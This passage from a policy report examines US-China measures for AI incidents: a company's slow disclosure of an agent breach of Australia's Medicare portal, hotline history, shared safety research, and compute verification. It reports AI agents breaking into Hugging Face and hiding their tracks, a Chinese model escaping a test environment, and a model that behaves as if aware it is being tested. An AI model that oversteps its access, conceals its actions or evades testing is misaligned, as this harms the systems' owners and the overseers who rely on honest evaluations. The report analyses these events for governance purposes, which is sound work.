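| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | At least 29 days |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | Almost 36 hours |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 4 days |
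| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the breach | 4 days |

Detection was the slowest step, taking up to two-thirds of the time between the breach and the email. OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old records after another incident, the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI then waited another four weeks, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It could have told Services Australia what it knew and sent corrections later. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, nine days before the email, and critics faulted OpenAI for not raising the breach there, HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* reports. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company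 had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and often received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. But even if Australian officials had acted within an hour, the government would have learned of the breach only about nine days sooner, still after a 12-week delay.

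New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers about 72 hours to report an incident, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. A similar duty to warn Australia, counted from 12 August, would have required a warning by 15 August, 26 days before the actual email but still eight weeks after the breach. A rule requiring developers to review within a week what their agents had done on other people's systems would have saved more time, and the two rules together would have required a warning by 29 June.

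Such a review would be expensive. OpenAI told Australians that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records, which would be over $180 million a year. A company that can afford to train frontier models can probably afford that, and checking new records as they arrive should cost less than searching a backlog.

The rule would also work better if it covered any unauthorised entry into a foreign government's systems, whether or not it harmed anyone, and sent the warning to that country's national cyber agency. California's law covers loss of control, but mostly where it causes death, injury or a much higher risk of catastrophe, so the Medicare breach might not have qualified. The law also sends reports to California's officials, who have no duty to tell Australia.

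Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. After the report, the company faced a public inquiry and a task force that is considering whether anyone broke the law. Another company might decide to keep quiet. A legal duty to report would discourage this if the penalty for hiding an accident were much heavier than for the accident itself. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

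A company's email would work even less well between rival states. Staff at a Chinese ministry who received one from OpenAI might take it for a hoax or a phishing attempt. They could more easily trust a message from an American government office they dealt with every week.

### When an accident looks like an attack

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident and *Fortune*.

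If the agents had entered a Chinese state bank instead, its security staff would have seen hundreds of intruders working together and covering their tracks, and might have traced some of them to American data centres. Investigators associate those signs with a well-funded state. Beijing already suspected that American models could be used this way. In September, China's minister of state security warned that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten the country's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chinese leaders would have found four days a long time to wait for an explanation.

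The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports Christopher LaRoche's view, from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion like this was not deliberate. The danger depends a lot on the target and the timing. An intrusion into a statistics website in a quiet month would cause a diplomatic row at most. If the same agents got into the power supply of a Chinese naval base while American warships were exercising nearby, officers might think the intrusion was the start of a war.

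*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* gives the example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military might then want to tell China that the drone's actions were unintended. China could need to send such messages too. In August 2026, according to The Standard, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

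### Calls that got through and calls that did not

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline. It carried typed text instead of speech so that translators could work carefully, and operators tested it every hour.

The United States and the Soviet Union first used the hotline in earnest during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the American planes flying towards the ship were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

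The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement set rules for encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft, after the two countries' warships had harassed each other and sometimes collided. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review recent incidents, and they continued to do so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Staff work there around the clock and mostly send routine notices, such as advance word of a missile test. In 2013 the United States and Russia decided to use the centres for cyber incidents as well. In 2016 the United States used the link to protest against Russian interference in its presidential election. The message settled little, presumably because Russia had interfered on purpose.

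Hotlines between the United States and China have a worse history. According to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, nobody in Beijing answered American calls on the leaders' hotline after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after the two countries' aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying Washington had not created the proper atmosphere. The defence line also requires 48 hours' notice, so it is useless for an incident that unfolds overnight.

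Poor equipment does not explain the silence in 2001 or 2023. One difference is that operators in Moscow exchanged messages with Washington every day, so nobody needed political permission to read one. A Chinese official who answered the phone in 2001 would have committed his government to a conversation before its leaders had decided what to say.

The subject of the call also mattered. In 1967 Johnson was explaining what his own forces were doing. In 2001 and 2023 the Americans wanted to discuss events for which each country blamed the other, and Beijing could show its anger by refusing to talk. China has been more forthcoming about its own actions. In September 2024 it gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, and giving that notice required no apology or argument about blame.

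These cases are too few to prove much, and the Soviet Union had a stronger motive to answer, because a misunderstanding could have led to nuclear war within minutes. But they suggest that Beijing would be more willing to use an AI channel for factual notices about each side's own accidents than for complaints about the other's behaviour.

### What the proposals would set up

Elmgren and Koh, writing for IAPS, propose a channel that follows much of this history. It would be voluntary and carry only technical facts, and officials would also use it for regular exchanges when nothing was wrong. It would cover accidents, theft and misuse by non-state groups, while other channels would handle attacks that one state blames on another. Civilian agencies would run it, because governments tend to cut military contacts first in a dispute.

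They suggest that the US State Department could host the American end, with technical help from CAISI, the body that tests frontier models. China's foreign ministry could host the Chinese end, with help from the internet regulator. CAISI may be too small to take this on alongside its existing work. Lee and Hedlin put its budget at $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's equivalent.

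Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. That would cover a failing power grid, but not the Medicare breach and perhaps not the one at Hugging Face. Such a narrow definition would keep out trivial messages, but years might pass between real alerts. Routine exchanges alone would then have to keep the channel in use.

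The proposal would limit the channel to two countries at first, because a small group is easier to run. But the first government known to have suffered such a breach was Australia's. The proposal would allow more members later, and Australia and countries that host large data centres would have good reason to ask to join.

Godek and Elmgren propose a broader standing dialogue, covering both military and civilian fields, in which governments would also agree on definitions and exchange information on risks. It would have subgroups for technical officials, companies and cyber specialists. But an angry government could cancel these meetings, so it would be safer to set up the basic warning line first and run it separately.

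*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis happens. IST, a non-profit group in California, is also working on CATALINK, a communications system meant to survive a crisis. Such a system would be valuable because an AI incident could disable the networks that officials need to warn each other.

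None of these plans would require a government to do anything in particular after an alert, and Elmgren and Koh rule out enforceable commitments. But even a voluntary channel could include a promise to acknowledge every message within an hour. Keeping it would take almost no effort, and the sender would at least know that someone had read the warning.

### Objections to sending warnings

A warning reveals to a rival that a company has lost control of a model, and it may hint at what the model can do. Intelligence agencies might also object, because a government that reports an accidental way into a rival's network loses the chance to use it. The warning can leave out the method of entry, but it still has to identify the system that needs repair.

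A government loses little by warning a rival early about an intrusion the rival would probably find anyway, and the warning may prevent a dangerous misreading. If the rival would never find the intrusion, the government is better off staying silent in the short run, so it will send the warning only if it expects similar warnings in return.

Many Americans doubt that China would warn the United States in return. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60 percent of the American companies published detailed information about new risks, while none of the Chinese companies did. But companies may tell their governments about risks they don't publish, so Beijing might still have information to share. The United States could start by sharing small incidents and stop if China shared nothing back.

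Warnings can also be wrong. A company might blame its AI agent for damage that a human hacker did, or report an intrusion that never happened. If senders state how confident they are in each warning, a later correction does little harm. Frequent false alarms would do more harm, because recipients would stop taking the channel seriously.

The hardest objection to answer is that a state could attack on purpose and then report an accident. Suppose China finds American AI agents in a government network and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. After a real accident, Washington would send a prompt explanation 80 percent of the time. After an attack, it would send a false one 50 percent of the time. China should then put the chance of an accident at about 62 percent if an explanation arrives and about 29 percent if none does.

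An explanation by itself is therefore only modest evidence. It is much stronger if it includes facts China can check, such as the hour the activity stopped and which other machines the agents entered. If an attacker would disclose such facts only 10 percent of the time, the chance that the incident was an accident rises to about 89 percent.

Falsely reporting a cyberattack as an accident also has disadvantages for the attacker. States usually try to hide their part in cyberattacks, but this report would admit that the intruders came from the attacker's own territory. The victim could close the security gap at once, whether or not it believed the report. The attacker also couldn't use the same excuse many times, because nobody would believe a government that reported its third accident at the same naval base.

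## Sharing safety research, test methods and expert contacts

Two governments that warn each other about accidents may still know very little about each other's AI when nothing has gone wrong. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that reduce this uncertainty without limiting what either side can build. They include setting up an incident channel, sending notices, exchanging information, inviting observers, comparing test results and holding regular meetings between experts. The idea comes from Cold War Europe, where the first version did not work very well.

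### Notice of military exercises

An army that gathers 30,000 soldiers near a border for training looks much like one about to invade. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states agreed to give each other 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. They could still hold as many exercises as they liked. The notice helped because an invader that gave it would lose the advantage of surprise, so neighbours could worry less about announced exercises and pay more attention to unannounced ones.

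But inviting observers was optional, and nobody had the right to check whether a notice was accurate. The measure failed in September 1981, when the Solidarity movement was challenging communist rule in Poland and other governments most wanted reassurance. The Soviet Union announced a large exercise nearby but did not give the number of troops, which was about 100,000.

The Stockholm agreement of 1986 fixed much of this. It lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and made states invite observers to exercises with at least 17,000 troops. Any member could also demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse. In August 1987 American officers went to see a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The agreement did not limit the size of armies, but it required at least a year's notice for the largest exercises.

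A government could give similar notice before one of its companies starts an unusually large training run. This would reassure a rival much less, because a state could announce every project except the most worrying one, and satellites would not reveal the omission. Sharing something useful in itself, such as a test or a safety method, depends less on being able to detect what a rival leaves out.

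### What the 2023 workshop proposed

In 2023 OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, brought together people from AI companies, government and universities to adapt confidence-building measures to AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes their proposals, which were hotlines, incident sharing and the five measures below.

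| Measure | Purpose | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| System cards, which describe a model's uses, limits and test results | Show outsiders what a developer thinks its model can do | Large American developers publish them routinely |
| Marks on AI-generated content | Help governments recognise a faked speech or video | China has required labels since September 2025 |
| Joint red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses | Let both sides see the same failures | Companies opened their models to a public event in Las Vegas in August 2023; friendly governments have run joint tests since 2024 |
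| Table-top exercises, in which officials act out a crisis | Teach each side how the other would respond | There is no public record of an official US-China exercise on AI |
| Shared test questions and data | Hold developers to the same standard | OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in 2025 |

Most sharing of safety research, test methods and expert contacts has taken place within countries, between companies or among friendly governments, so it provides little evidence of how such sharing would work between the United States and China.

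Some of these measures are also weaker than they look. Outsiders usually can't confirm what is in a system card, and Shoker and colleagues point out that rival states would have reasons to exaggerate or play down their models' abilities. Compressing an image file is enough to remove some watermarks. The workshop also suggested that a state could unilaterally promise to mark the AI-generated material it uses in diplomacy. Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, since revoked, came close to this by calling for guidance on how US agencies should label their AI-generated material.

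System cards might be most valuable for military AI. Shoker and colleagues recall that in 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its Aegis combat system misidentified the plane as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgment and didn't speak up. If a system card warned that crews tend to trust a system too much, a rival state could more easily believe that a strange action was a mistake.

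### Which knowledge rivals can share

Safety research is often hard to separate from performance research, although Shoker and colleagues regarded them as distinct, so that rivals could share one and keep the other to themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model towards the answers that people rate highly. The method made models less likely to give harmful answers, but it also made them much more useful, which helped to turn them into commercial chatbots.

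Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, therefore examine what could go wrong if rivals worked together on different kinds of safety research. They consider four risks:

- the work could make AI more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks;
- it could help the rival more than the state that shares it;
- it could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in an electricity grid;
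- it could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They conclude that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on protocols and verification research than on infrastructure or evaluations, but don't rule out the last two. They compared the risks but not the benefits, so cooperation in one of the harder areas could still bring greater benefits.

Protocols mostly contain what every party already knows, so two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how well companies should protect their models' weights, without describing their own defences. The main danger is political, because states and companies often use standards bodies to promote rules that favour their own industries.

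Research on verification is fairly safe to share because nobody learns to train a better model from a method for confirming how much compute a company used. But a rival that helped design the method could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

The risks of sharing infrastructure and evaluations vary widely. A computing cluster for joint safety research could also be used to train a dangerous model, whereas sharing software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect, reveals little. Rivals can compare how often their models make false statements without revealing any secrets, but a realistic test of attacks on power stations may require details of real power stations. Testers also look for prompts that bring out a model's full ability, and those prompts work just as well for ordinary users. For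 example, telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks.

How much of its lead a state loses by sharing a method depends partly on who already has it. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and shares a prompting technique worth one month of progress. If American developers already use the technique, only China gains, and the lead shrinks to six months. If scientists from both countries invent it together, both gain a month and the lead stays at seven. Joint research therefore reduces the lead less than sharing existing results does, but it also speeds up everyone's progress toward more powerful systems.

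Countries that lead in a technology sometimes share safety methods even with rivals. According to Bucknall and colleagues, in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. A reliable way to stop AI agents from copying themselves might be worth sharing for the same reason, provided it didn't also make the agents more capable.

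Sharing test questions can make them useless. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US testing body CAISSI (formerly CAISI). Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models become too well adapted to widely distributed tests, so a good test has to stay private. Canada's AI safety institute also recommends that testers publish their aims and methods but hold back data on weapons and cyberattacks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

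Rivals could avoid this problem by agreeing on a format and scoring method, then each writing their own questions. To check whether one set was harder, each could run its questions on the same open-weight model and share only the score.

### Agreeing on what to research

American and Chinese scientists already agree on much of what needs studying. In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to draw up *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

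The first text covered assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The second added preparing society for failures and misuse, because prevention had not been enough. It also prioritised safeguards that people can't easily remove from open-weight models, and tests that still work when a model recognises them as tests. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, examined Claude 4.6 but did not consider the results reliable evidence of its alignment, because the model so often indicated that it might be in a test.

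The contributors call such subjects "areas of mutual interest" and compare them with aviation safety, where Boeing and Airbus share information even though they compete for customers. The comparison somewhat understates the risk, because neither company has to worry that the other will use the information in a war.

Agreeing on priorities is also easy because it doesn't commit anyone to fund or share anything. Two contributors to the text work at a research institute under China's industry ministry, and others work for government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. No contributor is listed with a US government affiliation, so the text is weak evidence of what the US would accept.

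### Testing the same models together

Some governments have gone further and tested models together through the international network of AI safety and security institutes. The network has ten members, including the United States but not China, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a British government release. It has published three joint exercises.

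| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Japan, Britain |
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Two open-weight models | Two models acting as agents and two others as judges |
| Tasks | General knowledge, invented answers, several languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages; cybersecurity |

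The first exercise showed that small differences in method could change a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards in the second exercise worked better in some languages than in others. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that models responding in Kiswahili sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The third exercise was mainly about how to test agents, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) treats the scores as secondary. The AI judges in this exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

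Differences in test method, such as the number of attempts allowed, can change how dangerous a model appears. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will see it succeed 20 percent of the time, while a tester who allows ten will see at least one success about 89 percent of the time. One government could call the model fairly harmless and another could call it dangerous, although both had tested it honestly. If they were rivals, each might accuse the other of rigging the test.

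NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the network's first guidance document, recommends always scoring answers the same way. It allows testers to vary the prompts when measuring a model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. It also advises checking a sample of automated scores against human judgement. But it doesn't cover agents, attacks on safeguards or studies of how much a model helps people do harm, which are among the subjects that worry governments most.

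The network met in Seoul in July 2026 as it completed this guidance, and it plans to work on agents next. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025. The United States had helped lead the first exercise but did not take part in the third. It has remained active in the network, and CAISI said in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

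Adan and colleagues also found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running any models. There is no record of Canada running any either, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Friendly governments may accept this division of work, but China would be unlikely to trust a score from a test that only an American or British institute had run, and the United States would be unlikely to trust one from a test run only by a Chinese institute. Rivals would each need to run the test themselves, so they would need even more precise instructions than the network does.

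### Talks between experts

Unofficial dialogues, or Track II talks, bring together experts and former officials who don't speak for their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds on AI and international security since October 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues. Each side has also released three reports on AI terms, which could help officials agree on a shared vocabulary.

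The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023 and bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The *Financial Times* reported that staff of OpenAI and Anthropic also met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. The Singapore meetings are newer and include government officials as well as scientists and companies.

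Published texts show how one research idea spread. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, the International Dialogues called for research into verifying claims about AI systems. Bucknall and colleagues cited that meeting when they included verification among the areas they studied. The 2026 Singapore text cites Bucknall and colleagues on areas of mutual interest, including some kinds of verification. Singapore's government organised the meeting that produced the text, but no government signed the text as an agreement.

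There is less evidence that experts influenced the agreements between Washington and Beijing. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua writes that unofficial talks build a consensus that can eventually support official ones. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Sun's colleague Xiao Qian called for better communication about major AI incidents, and in September the two governments agreed on an incident channel. But American think tanks had proposed the same thing, and officials could have thought of it themselves. It is also unclear whether experts influenced the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, which followed a similar promise by the United States, Britain and France. A draft or a negotiator's account could show that an idea came from the experts, but neither seems to be public.

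The participants' lack of authority to commit their governments is one objection to such talks, but it also lets them explore ideas that officials would find too risky to raise. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The project showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitoring on its territory, and two years later the American and Soviet governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The scientists still needed Mikhail Gorbachev's approval, and their lack of authority mattered less because they had access to him.

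Chinese participants may also have less freedom to depart from official policy. An American who hears the government's position from a Tsinghua scholar learns something about that position, but perhaps not much about what the scholar thinks.

### Does talking replace restraint?

Expert meetings and joint tests could also give governments an excuse not to slow AI development. The Cold War evidence is mixed. The year after signing the Helsinki agreement, the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles, which could reach all of Western Europe. The Stockholm agreement came shortly before a 1987 treaty that eliminated the SS-20 and a 1990 treaty that limited tanks and artillery in Europe. Gorbachev's change of policy probably explains most of the difference, so neither case shows that confidence-building measures prevented or caused restraint.

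Expert exchanges between Washington and Beijing can displace little restraint at present, because the two governments are not negotiating a joint slowdown. The risk that research replaces restraint may be greater within each country, where a minister facing demands for a safety law could point to a research programme instead. The 2026 Singapore text acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives to use them. A government that shares research with its rival could reduce the risk of such substitution by reporting each year which of the shared results its own developers have used.

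## Checking whether a state keeps its word

Most of the steps described so far depend on what one government chooses to tell another. Limiting AI development on that basis would be too risky, but verification can replace some of the missing trust.

Suppose a government gains 4 if it breaks an agreement unnoticed and loses 6 if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is *d*, its expected gain from cheating is 4(1 − *d*) − 6*d*, which is negative once *d* passes 0.4. Above that threshold, even a government with bad intentions does better by complying, so its rival can trust it enough for mutual restraint without thinking any better of its intentions. The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. If a government lost only 1 when caught, inspectors would have to catch more than 80 percent of violations to deter it.

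### Why states refuse inspectors

States rarely agree to arms inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspections must be open enough to reveal cheating without teaching the inspecting state so much that it gains a military advantage. An officer looking for banned missiles at an air base also learns where the fuel tanks are and how many guards work at night. When the same access would reveal both cheating and military secrets, there may be no level of access that both sides can accept.

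Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies could count the hulls and no state had to admit inspectors. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors inside the factories. Britain refused to allow this, partly because the inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were.

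A state that refuses inspections to protect itself can also look guilty. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors at his palaces and security service, and American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman think he was protecting himself, since the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. If an American data centre turned away Chinese inspectors to protect military secrets, Beijing could wrongly conclude that the United States was hiding a violation.

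States sometimes limit an agreement to what they can check. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the difference between the United States and the Soviet Union over a complete ban on nuclear tests could be summed up by the number of inspections allowed each year. The Soviet Union would accept up to three, and the United States wanted seven. That August the two countries and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which others could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground.

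### Missiles and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can get around the problem. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could easily miss them. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, but dropped the idea when its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same right to enter American factories. Under the final treaty, each side could station inspectors at the gate of one missile factory and visit listed bases at short notice.

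The Soviet factory also made a permitted missile, the SS-25, which looked much like the banned SS-20. American inspectors at the gate used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was an SS-20 without revealing the SS-25's design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another device, which told the two missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged that risk acceptable. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

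The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989.

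Inspectors might not have found it either, because growing bacteria for vaccines takes much the same equipment as growing them for weapons. Members later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. This is a severe case of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

### Finding chips and data centres

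Checking frontier AI is currently more like checking battleships than biological weapons, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into confirming that declared computing is what its owner claims and confirming that there is no undeclared computing.

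Inspectors could begin looking for undeclared computing at chip factories. So few companies make advanced chips and their memory that inspectors at a few sites could record each chip and follow it to a registered data centre. Taiwan and South Korea would be among the first to see the records, which would give them influence over an agreement between larger powers. China would also have to admit inspectors to its chip factories. Companies might object to a register that reveals their customers, and armed forces might not want to disclose where they keep their computers.

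A register of new chips also misses those already sold. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to an owner. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Large data centres are easier to find than loose chips, and a state can look for them in satellite images without asking permission. A site that draws 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, usually has cooling equipment rarely seen on other buildings of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container cooled by an ordinary air conditioner.

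A data centre would show up in electricity records as a heavy load that barely changes between day and night. But those records are available only if the host country hands them over, and bitcoin mines and aluminium smelters have a similar pattern. Deliberate concealment can make a data centre even harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They also think intelligence agencies may have better detection methods than those described in published research.

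### How visible is a large training run?

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and a state secretly starts one of exactly that size. Assume that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's advertised maximum, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking. The run then needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

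Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the state needs about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts, roughly the electricity used by 37,000 American homes. At 2025 prices, the chips alone would cost about $1 billion. A new site for them would be more than four times the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably find, and a purchase of 32,000 chips should be traceable at the factories.

A patient or ingenious state could make a training run harder to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The table applies this and two other changes separately to the same run.

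| Change | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| The run lasts two years instead of 90 days | 4,000 | 5.5 MW |
| Two years of better algorithms, for the same ability | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| Ten sites share the run, with a fifth of the computing wasted | 4,000 | 5.6 MW |

Any one of these changes takes each site below 10 megawatts. Stretching a run over two years is unattractive in a race, because the model would be out of date before it was finished, but it would be more attractive under an agreement that had stopped everyone else. Splitting a run between sites is harder, since the chips have to keep exchanging results. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that developers will be able to split runs with little loss of efficiency, but this is a deliberately pessimistic assumption and they did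 not measure the loss. The traffic between the sites would also be a clue that a run was being split.

Computing done after the initial training makes the limit harder to define. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and its developers adjust it to favor whatever worked. If an agreement counted only the first stage, a state could train a model with 10^25 operations and then use nine times as many on reinforcement learning. Much of that second stage is generating answers, which resembles serving customers. A developer can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which no limit on training covers.

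The easiest place to hide a training run may be a data centre that everyone knows about. A site with 320,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year using only 2.5 percent of its chips. To detect this, inspectors would have to account for the site's computing with a margin of error below 2.5 percent, and satellite images would not help them do that.

### Checking what the chips are doing

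Baker and colleagues describe a way to account for the computing done at known data centres. The owner declares every job, inspectors check a sample of them, and sensors measure the chips' total use. If the declared jobs add up to 70 percent of a site's capacity but the sensors show 95 percent in use, the owner has to explain the difference.

Inspectors can use cryptographic commitments to check a sample of a training run without taking the owner's secrets. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file, but the owner can't later swap the file without changing the string. The owner would save the state of the model at regular points during training and give inspectors a commitment for each. Inspectors would then pick stretches of training at random, and a separate computer would repeat them and compare the results. The comparison would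 have to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time it is run. If 5 percent of the stretches were false and inspectors chose 50, they would have a 92 percent chance of catching at least one.

Harack and colleagues would repeat the computations in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, so that neither can read the other's data and only the verdict comes out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes gathering evidence for such checks by recording what passes between a data centre and the outside world. This requires no changes to the chips, but someone still has to work out from the record whether the activity was allowed.

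There is now some experimental evidence for the sensors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted work (idling and answering requests), so it had no examples of cheating. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

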